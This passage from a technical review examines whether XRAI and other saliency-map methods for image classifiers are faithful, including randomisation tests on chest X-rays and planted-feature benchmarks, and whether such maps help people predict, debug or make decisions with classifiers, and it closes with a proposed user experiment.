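That exact coincidence is unlikely across a whole image. By completeness, the attributions must also add up to a different total whenever the two networks' scores change by different amounts between the baselines and the photograph. The attributions therefore almost certainly depend on the weights to some extent. Experiments on XRAI itself would be needed to measure how much of that dependence survives in the ranking, or in a heat map rescaled to fill the colour range. The digit example tests only IG, and it uses shuffled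 labels rather than random weights.

### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) tested XRAI in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They used one collection of 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) and another of 14,863 for pneumonia. They trained InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 classifiers only on whether an image showed the disease, and used doctors' outlines or boxes as the reference for where it was.

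The first test measured localisation by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the reference area, and recall is the share of the reference area that the map highlights. The table compares XRAI with networks trained directly on the outlines or boxes, and with an "average mask", which is the sum of all the reference areas in the training and validation data and is the same for every X-ray.

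| Source of the map | Pneumothorax AUPRC | Pneumonia AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 (U-Net) | 0.596 (RetinaNet) |
| XRAI | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average mask | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| IG with SmoothGrad (worst method) | 0.024 | 0.160 |

XRAI was the best of the eight methods on both datasets and the only one significantly better than the average mask. This is surprisingly good, given that Google advises against using XRAI on X-rays. It still did far worse than the U-Net, and Arun and colleagues recommend a dedicated localisation network for finding the disease.

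The randomisation test replaced InceptionV3's weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down until every layer was random. A method passed if the SSIM between its original and final maps was lower than the average SSIM between its maps of 50 random pairs of X-rays. The idea is that random weights should change a map at least as much as switching to another patient does.

| Method | Pneumothorax, random weights | Pneumothorax, threshold | Pneumonia, random weights | Pneumonia, threshold |
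|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.565 | 0.314 | 0.253 | 0.315 |
| IG | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| IG with SmoothGrad | 0.567 | 0.501 | 0.324 | 0.600 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |

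Only XRAI and IG failed on both datasets. Several of the other results were too close to their thresholds to mean much. On pneumothorax, guided backpropagation passed by 0.004 and the gradient failed by 0.011, the reverse of what Adebayo and colleagues found. XRAI missed its thresholds by 0.183 and 0.077, and those failures are harder to dismiss. Binder and colleagues' point about trained lower layers doesn't explain XRAI's failures, because no trained layers remained by the end of this test.

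Arun and colleagues describe XRAI as invariant to the trained weights, but their own localisation results contradict this if it means that the weights have no effect. On both datasets, XRAI's maps matched the diseased areas significantly better when the network was trained than when it was random. The weights therefore affected where XRAI placed its high scores, even though SSIM registered too little change.

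XRAI also had the most repeatable maps. For two InceptionV3 networks trained separately on the same data, the SSIM between XRAI maps was 0.643 on pneumothorax and 0.836 on pneumonia. Between InceptionV3 and DenseNet121, it was 0.487 on pneumothorax and 0.754 on pneumonia. All four scores were the highest among the eight methods, and 0.836 was also higher than the score for two separately trained RetinaNets (0.802).

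On pneumothorax, a trained network's XRAI maps were more similar to those of a random network (SSIM 0.814) than to those of another trained network (0.643). This is hard to explain. If SSIM measured shared evidence, we would expect the two trained networks' maps to be more similar, as they were on pneumonia.

### Could the segments explain both results?

XRAI segments the X-ray without using the network, so it starts from the same segments for every network. This could make XRAI look both repeatable and insensitive to the weights. Arun and colleagues didn't test this inference, but the SSIM formula makes it plausible.

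In a window that lies inside a single region in both maps, the variances and the covariance are zero. The second factor of SSIM is then $C_2 / C_2 = 1$, its maximum, so SSIM depends only on the means. If the region's value is 0.3 in one map and 0.6 in the other, the SSIM is still 0.80. Noisy pixel maps with equal means scored only 0.04 in the earlier example, so differences between flat maps lower SSIM far less than differences between grainy ones.

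Flatness raises the threshold for region maps too, but shared borders raise only the SSIM between maps of the same X-ray. Suppose 70% of the windows in any XRAI map each lie entirely within a single region, where the map is flat. Two maps of the same X-ray with the same borders are then both flat in 70% of windows, while two maps of different X-rays, with unrelated borders, are both flat in only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. If the SSIM averages 0.8 in windows where both maps are flat and zero elsewhere, the overall SSIM is 0.56 for the same X-ray and 0.39 for different ones. XRAI would then fail the test even if its region scores were completely random.

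The real effect may be smaller. XRAI selects segments from six overlapping segmentations, so the borders in the final map shift somewhat with the scores. Chest X-rays also look alike, so maps of different patients share some borders. Shared borders can't explain the odd pneumothorax result, because all maps of one X-ray are built from the same pool of segments.

Arun and colleagues suggest that XRAI is repeatable because combining small regions into larger ones reduces the variation between networks. That probably contributes, but some of the repeatability may just come from building both networks' maps from the same region outlines.

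A control with random scores would separate these possibilities:

1. Compute the XRAI map of the trained network and keep its pool of segments.
2. Replace the IG scores with random ones that have the same spread and smoothness, and run the same ranking loop. Repeat this about 20 times per image.
3. Compute the SSIM between the trained network's map and each of these random maps.
4. Compare the average with the SSIM for the randomised network.

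If random scores gave about 0.81 on pneumothorax, the randomised network's 0.814 would be no evidence that XRAI ignores the weights. If they gave 0.50, the randomised network would be adding something that resembles the trained map, perhaps the edges of the X-ray. Random scores would also show how much of the repeatability results, 0.643 and 0.836, comes from the segments.

A test without SSIM would also help. An analyst can fix one segmentation without overlaps, average the signed IG scores in each segment, and compute the rank correlation between the trained and randomised networks' segment averages, which directly measures whether the ranking changes.

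Brocki, Marchadour and colleagues (2022) ran a version of the control for a different purpose in *Evaluation of importance estimators in deep learning classifiers for Computed Tomography*. Their ResNet-50 recognised whether a patient had received a contrast agent before a chest scan. They passed several pixel maps through XRAI's segmentation and used the Dice coefficient (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas) to measure the overlap with areas that a clinical expert had marked on 290 slices.

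Random scores reached a Dice coefficient of 0.09, compared with 0.34 to 0.64 for real maps, so the segments alone didn't produce a good match with the expert. This is reassuring about localisation but leaves the question about SSIM open.

Their random scores were also independent from pixel to pixel, which makes the control too easy to beat. Averaging removes most of the noise from large segments, so almost all the segments at the top of the random ranking are small. Smoother noise, or the real segment scores in shuffled order, would give large segments a fair chance of ranking near the top.

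### Why overlap with an object doesn't prove faithfulness

XRAI also localises well on photographs. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared maps with object outlines from an ImageNet segmentation dataset. As before, AUC measures how often object pixels outrank background pixels. F1 combines precision and recall, and the error is the average difference between map and outline.

| Map | AUC | F1 | Mean absolute error |
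|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.219 |
| IG, four random baselines | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.223 |

XRAI's lead is much larger here than on the performance information curves, where Grad-CAM scored about the same. Kapishnikov and colleagues note that the two kinds of test rank the methods similarly, and take this as support for using the curves when no outlines are available. But both kinds of test may favour connected areas whose borders follow the edges of objects, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm that the maps are faithful.

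For the wolf classifier that relied on snow, a perfectly faithful map would rank all the snow above the animal. Its AUC against an outline of the animal would be 0, the worst possible score. An edge detector would score far better without using the classifier. In a medical example from Arun and colleagues, a chest tube is a sign that a patient has a pneumothorax, but much of the tube lies outside the outline of the disease. If the classifier relied on the tube, marking it would lower a map's score.

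A sparse map can also be faithful yet overlap little with the object. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (Somani and Prasad, 2025), a position paper on using attribution maps as training labels for segmentation, gives the example of a map that marks only a bird's belly.

Researchers compared attribution maps for a ResNet-50 with human outlines on several datasets, using intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the combined area. On Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.70, IG 0.55, LIME 0.46 and Kernel SHAP 0.40. LIME and Kernel SHAP score superpixels, so the comparison includes region methods, though not XRAI. IoU doesn't measure whether the parts of the objects that the maps missed affected the network's prediction.

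Somani and Prasad also used SAM 2 masks of whole objects in place of human outlines. They chose SAM 2's starting points from the attribution maps, using high-scoring pixels to mark the object and low-scoring ones to mark the background. The masks are therefore not an independent check on the maps. If a map highlights the water instead of the boat, SAM 2 may outline the water.

A combination of several maps, refined by SAM 2, reached an IoU of 78.4% on Pascal VOC, compared with 79.4% for a network trained on full outlines. Somani and Prasad attribute this to SAM's ability to correct and extend the maps, not to the quality of the maps themselves. The same caution applies to XRAI, because when a segmentation algorithm fills in the rest of a dog, the overlap improves without any new evidence that the classifier used the whole dog.

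In the CT study by Brocki and colleagues, ordinary IG with absolute values had the second-highest Dice coefficient of the seven methods (0.63) when its scores were grouped into XRAI's segments. The same IG scores came last among the real methods on a test that masked pixels and tracked the network's accuracy. The masking test used single pixels and the Dice test used regions, so part of the gap may come from the grouping. Even so, anyone choosing a method by its match with the expert, which the Dice coefficient measures, would have had little warning of the poor masking result.

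### Planting the answer

When no reference map exists, researchers can build a task whose answer they control. Yona and Greenfeld, for example, used pairs of photographs in which only one picture determines the label, so a map of a well-trained network should mark that picture. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation did so in the examples shown. The study includes no region methods.

The pairs would be simple to adapt for XRAI by comparing the sums over the two pictures. But they would be an easy test, because the segmentation is likely to follow the seam between the pictures. A thin or faint feature would be a harder test, closer to the cases where XRAI is likely to fail, such as the watermark that dilation moved down the ranking.

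*FunnyBirds* (2023) introduces a dataset of 50,500 computer-generated images of 50 invented bird species. Each bird has five parts (beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail), and the dataset records which pixels belong to each. A researcher can delete one part and measure how much the class score falls. Because every species has all five parts, deleting one never turns the bird into a valid example of another species.

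The design works for both region and pixel maps, because one can sum either kind of attribution within each part. Suppose deleting the beak lowers the score by 0.5 and deleting the tail lowers it by 0.1. A map meant to show the effect of removal should give the beak the higher total. The eyes would be especially worth checking with XRAI, because the method's 5-pixel dilation mixes very small parts with their surroundings. Good results on cartoon-like birds with clean outlines would not guarantee good results where outlines are unclear, as with fur against snow.

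Known shortcuts are the third kind of planted answer. The backdoor benchmark tests pixel maps. Hinns and Martens's experiment with watermarked zebras and Telnoff and colleagues' experiment with scanned documents test regions, but neither shows whether XRAI's own colour segments would isolate a shortcut that nobody had already identified.

Planting a feature also doesn't guarantee that the network uses it. The ResNet18 trained on pairs got almost a quarter of them wrong, and in those cases it may have relied on the other picture. Researchers should therefore check that the network uses the planted feature by changing it and measuring the effect on the network's score. Otherwise a map could be marked wrong for correctly showing that the network had learned something else.

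### What no map of this kind can guarantee

Passing a set of planted tests shows only that a method works on those tasks. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, such as IG and SHAP, can't work for every model. A method is linear if its map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps. When the class of models is flexible enough, as neural networks are, conclusions drawn from these maps about how a model behaves near an input can be no better than random guesses.

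A function of one pixel shows the difficulty. Let the pixel have a value of 0.6, with black at 0 and white at 1, and compare two models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = x + 10x(x - 0.6)(x - 1)$$

The extra term is zero at 0, 0.6 and 1, so the models agree at both baselines and at the pixel's actual value. With only one input, completeness determines the attribution, so IG gives both models 0.6 from the black baseline and −0.4 from the white one. But the slope at 0.6 is 1 for $f$ and −1.4 for $g$, so brightening the pixel slightly raises $f$'s score and lowers $g$'s.

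The same holds for a whole image if the score is a sum of such functions, one for each pixel. The two models then have identical IG maps and therefore identical XRAI maps, although the theorems were not written about XRAI.

Maps can still be useful despite the theorems. In this example, the attributions correctly give the effect of replacing the pixel with black or white, but not the effect of small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, and show that running the model repeatedly on relevant inputs can then do better than a more elaborate attribution method. An engineer who wants to know whether a little less snow would change the husky's "wolf" score should remove a little snow from the photograph and run the classifier again.

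## Whether the maps help people

A faithful map is useful only if it helps people do something better. Researchers have tested whether maps help people predict a classifier's output, spot its errors, find a shortcut it has learned, and make joint decisions with it. Heat maps helped most when the classifier relied on a large, visible background. On harder tasks they often added little and sometimes made people less accurate. None of these experiments included XRAI.

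### Predicting the classifier's output

People who understand a classifier should be able to predict its answers on new images. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,150 people online and, after screening, kept about 240 for each of three tasks. Each participant studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Some groups also saw a heat map with each image they studied. Nobody saw maps during the tests, so participants had to learn a rule from the maps instead of reading the answers off them. One control group saw maps from an algorithm that marks visually striking areas without using the classifier.

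The first task used a husky and wolf classifier that relied on the background. The classifier got half the images wrong, so knowing the animals didn't help. The second task used leaves from two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which a ResNet-50 often confuses. The table gives each group's percentage accuracy, averaged over the three tasks, with about 30 people per group. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and measures the change in the score.

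| Shown with the training images | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No map | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Map made without the classifier | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Gradient | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |
| Integrated gradients (IG) | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |

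Grad-CAM's gain of 21 percentage points on the husky task is the largest effect in any of these studies. It is also stronger evidence than the original husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, which had no separate control group.

On the fox task, no map helped. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows which part of the image matters but not which property of that part. If a map marks the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the classifier uses the ears' shape, size or colour. Their explanation is supported by their finding that the areas the maps highlighted for the two classes looked much more alike on the fox task than on the others. The study had only three tasks, so this remains a hypothesis. It fits the results better than the explanation that the maps were unfaithful to the classifier, since maps with better deletion scores were, if anything,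 slightly less useful.

### Spotting errors

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a ResNet-34's label for an image was right. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence score. The pool of images had equal numbers of correctly labeled photographs, mislabeled photographs, and mislabeled adversarial images. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements. Extremal perturbation uses masking to search for a small area that keeps the class score high.

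| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Map of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images of the predicted class | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, Grad-CAM helped participants no more than a map that ignored the classifier, and neither helped more than the confidence score alone. Similar training images helped more, perhaps because participants could see when the photograph didn't resemble them. On dog breeds, showing similar training images lowered participants' accuracy, as did extremal perturbation. Most participants couldn't tell similar breeds apart, and on the adversarial dog images, all of the explanations tended to make them agree with the classifier's wrong answer.

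The study could have missed a small benefit. The participants' scores on ImageNet had a standard deviation of about 8 points. With that spread and 30 people per group, a difference must be about 6 points for an experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Nguyen and colleagues also tested 11 machine learning researchers, who scored 68.0% with Grad-CAM and 76.7% with similar images, but that sample is too small to support a firm conclusion.

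*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 experiments with 50 people each. In one, participants saw a photograph of a bird and the Grad-CAM map for the classifier's prediction, but not the name of the predicted species, and judged whether the prediction was right. They believed 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. At these rates, if half of the predictions were correct, participants would judge 52.6% of them correctly, barely better than guessing. If 90% were correct, they would judge 68.4% correctly, whereas someone who believed every prediction would be right 90% of the time.

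Kim and colleagues attribute the result to confirmation bias, a tendency to find support for what one has just been told. This may be right, but the experiment had no group without maps, because without a map or a species name participants would have had no basis for judging the predictions. So although people trusted wrong predictions when they had a map, the experiment doesn't show that the map caused the trust.

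Another experiment showed people four maps of the same bird, one for each of four candidate species, and asked which species was correct. When the classifier was right, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time. When it was wrong, they chose correctly only 26.4% of the time, close to the 25% expected from guessing, though they could still identify the species the classifier had chosen 53.6% of the time. The maps therefore helped people identify the classifier's prediction, but barely helped them identify the correct species when that prediction was wrong.

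### Finding a shortcut

An engineer inspecting a classifier usually doesn't know what is wrong with it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, predictions and one kind of map, then answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale.

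Testers who saw gradient or SmoothGrad maps gave a sound classifier a median rating of 4 and a classifier that relied on the background a median of 2. Testers who saw IG maps gave both a median of 3. In all three groups, most people noticed that the background-reliant classifier's maps highlighted something they hadn't expected, but some recommended the classifier anyway. Testers more firmly rejected classifiers with other faults, such as a randomised top layer, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. The experiment had no group without maps, so it can't show how much the maps contributed.

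The follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), had such a group. The researchers recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They warned a randomly chosen group of participants that the classifier might rely on a spurious cue, and told the others nothing. The table gives median ratings on the same five-point scale. TCAV measures how strongly a concept that the user names in advance, such as stripes, affects a class. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction.

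| Shown to participants | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As Adebayo and colleagues conclude, no method led people without a warning to reject the faulty classifier, but SmoothGrad did lower their ratings of it. People who saw only predictions gave both classifiers a median rating of 4, while those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave the faulty one a 3. That is the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant was undecided about a classifier that should have been rejected. Only TCAV with a warning brought the median below 3, and TCAV can test for a shortcut only if someone has already thought of it.

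These results look much worse for heat maps than the 21-point gain on the husky task. Part of the difference may come from what participants were asked. Someone can notice that a classifier uses the background and still recommend it because its answers are right, but noticing is enough to predict its output. Colin and colleagues also chose their husky and wolf images so that the classifier got half of them wrong, which exposes a shortcut far more often than an ordinary sample would. A map can't mark a watermark in a photograph that has none, so Adebayo and colleagues advise computing maps for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class it favours, which an engineer can do only if they already suspect a cue.

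### Making joint decisions

In practice, people combine a classifier's answer with their own knowledge and rarely have to outguess it. To estimate how well this would work on ordinary photographs, Nguyen and colleagues excluded the adversarial images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in ImageNet. Using a confidence threshold to accept or reject the classifier's label gave the right verdict 80.8% of the time. People who saw the confidence score reached 84.8%, and people who also saw a heat map reached up to 88.8%.

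The extra 4 points are hard to credit to attribution, because the map made without the classifier was among those that beat the threshold by 6 to 8 points. People shown that map rejected more labels than other participants did, which raises accuracy on wrong labels whatever the map shows. On dog breeds, people shown confidence scores or heat maps did worse than the threshold alone, which was right 81.1% of the time. Only those shown similar training images did better, at 82.9%.

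In *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading* (2019), Sayres, Taly and colleagues tested heat maps with doctors, who know more about their images than these participants knew about dogs. Ten ophthalmologists graded diabetic eye disease in 1,796 retinal photographs without help, with the model's predicted grades, or with both the grades and an IG heat map. The table gives the results for detecting moderate or worse disease.

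| Help | Diseased patients detected | Other patients correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.4% | 96.6% |
| Predicted grades | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Predicted grades and IG map | 88.7% | 95.5% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from the grades. If 100 of every 1,000 patients had moderate or worse disease, doctors who also saw the map would find about one more of them and raise about five more false alarms. The confidence intervals overlap, so neither difference is certain. On the full five-level scale, seeing the grades and the map together made doctors more accurate for patients with the disease but less accurate for patients without it. The drop is likely because a heat map always highlights something, and a doctor may mistake a highlighted patch of healthy retina for a lesion.

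The maps may still help in particular cases. *Using a deep learning algorithm and integrated gradient explanation to assist grading* (Taly, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), an earlier abstract from the same project, describes a study of nine doctors. Their accuracy for diseased patients was 47.5% without help, 56.9% with grades, and 61.5% with grades and maps. The maps helped most when the model was uncertain, the photograph was poor, or doctors tended to miss a feature, such as scars from laser treatment.

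More recent work has tried boxes instead of heat maps. Djoumessi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy*, used a BagNet, a network that scores small patches of the retina separately and averages the scores. The highest-scoring patches therefore contributed most to its answer, and no separate attribution method is needed. Six ophthalmologists screened for early disease without help, with the model's prediction and confidence, or with those plus up to 12 boxes around the highest-scoring patches. Djoumessi and colleagues report that the system improved accuracy on mild disease by 17.5% and reduced screening time by about 25%.

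Those figures are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the boxes add to the prediction. Three of the six doctors also co-wrote the paper. But the study does test whether regions can help people make a hard decision, using a model that was wrong on a quarter of the images by design. That makes it a better template for testing XRAI than a survey of opinions.

### What people prefer

In *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI*, Manz, Bäcker and colleagues (2025) asked 15 pathologists at a German hospital to compare five kinds of map. The maps explained a network that assigns Gleason grades, which describe how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. The pathologists ranked the maps in 44 evaluations of ten slides. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that better handles images with several objects, came first in 65.9% of the rankings. Grad-CAM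 most often came second, IG third, guided backpropagation fourth and the plain gradient last.

The pathologists rated Grad-CAM++ at 3.52 on a scale from 1 to 5 for marking the areas of interest precisely, compared with 2.89 for IG. This is surprising, since Grad-CAM++ maps are much coarser. Pathologists probably take precision to mean covering the right glands.

In 27 of the 44 evaluations, the pathologist agreed that the explanations made the AI more trustworthy. Manz and colleagues didn't measure whether the maps changed anyone's diagnosis. More trust is an improvement only if pathologists trust the network less when it is wrong, and this study couldn't test that because the network had graded these ten slides mostly correctly.

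A mistake in the study shows that a ranking may depend little on faithfulness. One of the two Grad-CAM displays was inverted and highlighted the areas that mattered least, yet the pathologists still ranked Grad-CAM second. The other display showed each grade separately, and most of the pathologists preferred it for Grad-CAM, so they may have based their ranking on it. Some also confused the explanation with the diagnosis, because red usually marks malignant tissue in their work but here marked high attribution.

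People can like explanations that don't help them. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, participants said they would switch from a model with explanations to one without them only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate in low-risk uses, or 10.9 points in high-risk ones. Largely the same people had struggled to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and their ratings of how well they understood the method fell once they saw their scores.

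Preference studies at least provide evidence from users, which most medical imaging work lacks. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (Fahad, Sadib and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies from 2020 to 2025 and found only one that evaluated explanations with clinicians. No radiologist or other expert had assessed most of the heat maps.

### Are regions easier to use than pixels?

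Kapishnikov and colleagues designed XRAI partly because they thought people could read connected regions more easily than scattered pixels. No published experiment seems to have had people use XRAI maps to carry out a task, or to have compared a region map with the pixel map it was computed from. The closest evidence comes from Grad-CAM, whose maps are coarse and connected like XRAI's.

Grad-CAM beat IG by 11 points on the husky task, but IG was ahead by 0.8 on the leaves. This is plausibly because a coarse map is enough to show that a classifier depends on snow, while telling the leaves apart may require details such as veins and edges. If so, XRAI should help more with broad cues than with fine ones. But Grad-CAM and IG differ in much more than coarseness, so the comparison can't show that grouping pixels was what helped.

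Colin and colleagues also measured how complex each map was by how well it compressed as a JPEG file. The simplest maps were the most useful on the husky task, but there was no clear pattern on the leaves. Nguyen and colleagues had planned to include IG and the plain gradient but dropped both after a pilot, judging the maps too noisy to be useful. That decision is understandable, but it removed the comparison that would have tested the claim. In the survey by Knab and colleagues, respondents preferred segments from Segment Anything to smaller superpixels, but this doesn't test the claim either, since both kinds of map consisted of regions.

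### An experiment that would test XRAI

A direct test needs the same images, the same classifiers and the same pixel scores for both kinds of map. It could work as follows:

1. Train three versions of one classifier: one with a broad shortcut, such as snow behind every wolf, one with a thin shortcut, such as a watermark, and one with neither.
2. Confirm each shortcut by adding the cue to images that lack it and counting how often the prediction switches to the class it favours. Adebayo and colleagues require more than 85% for a faulty classifier and less than 10% for a sound one.
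3. Compute IG from black and white baselines, and build the XRAI map from those same scores. Use the same colours and highlight the same share of the image in both.
4. Assign each person at random to one classifier and one of four displays: no map, the pixel map, the XRAI map, or a sham map made of XRAI's segments with their scores shuffled. Everyone sees the label and the confidence score.
5. After a set of training images, ask people to write down what the classifier seems to rely on, without mentioning shortcuts.
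6. Show new images without maps, and ask people to predict the classifier's output.
7. Show further images with maps, half of them wrongly labeled, and ask whether each label is right. Then ask for the person's own answer.
8. Only at the end, ask people how useful they found the display.

Studies need to report results for correct and wrong labels separately. Suppose the XRAI map raises the share of correct labels that people accept from 70% to 80%, and the share of wrong ones from 50% to 60%. Accuracy on the balanced test would stay at 60%, but people would be more trusting and no better at finding errors. With a classifier that is usually right, the same change would raise accuracy and so look like an improvement.

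The sham map would show whether any benefit comes from XRAI's ranking or just from seeing the image divided into tidy shapes.

Detecting a 3-point difference in accuracy between two groups takes about 110 people in each, if scores vary as much as they did in the ImageNet study. That comes to roughly 1,300 people for the 12 combinations of classifier and display. At the $12 an hour that Kim and colleagues paid, 20-minute sessions would cost about $5,400 in wages. Groups of that size would also be large enough to detect the difference between a shortcut that 30% of people notice and one that 50% notice.

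XRAI should do best with the snow, which fills whole segments. The pixel map may well do better with the watermark, because XRAI's dilation can place the watermark lower in the ranking. Results from online volunteers might not carry over to radiologists or engineers, who know their images and have reasons to doubt the model. A smaller group of specialists should therefore repeat at least the error-spotting task on images from their own field.
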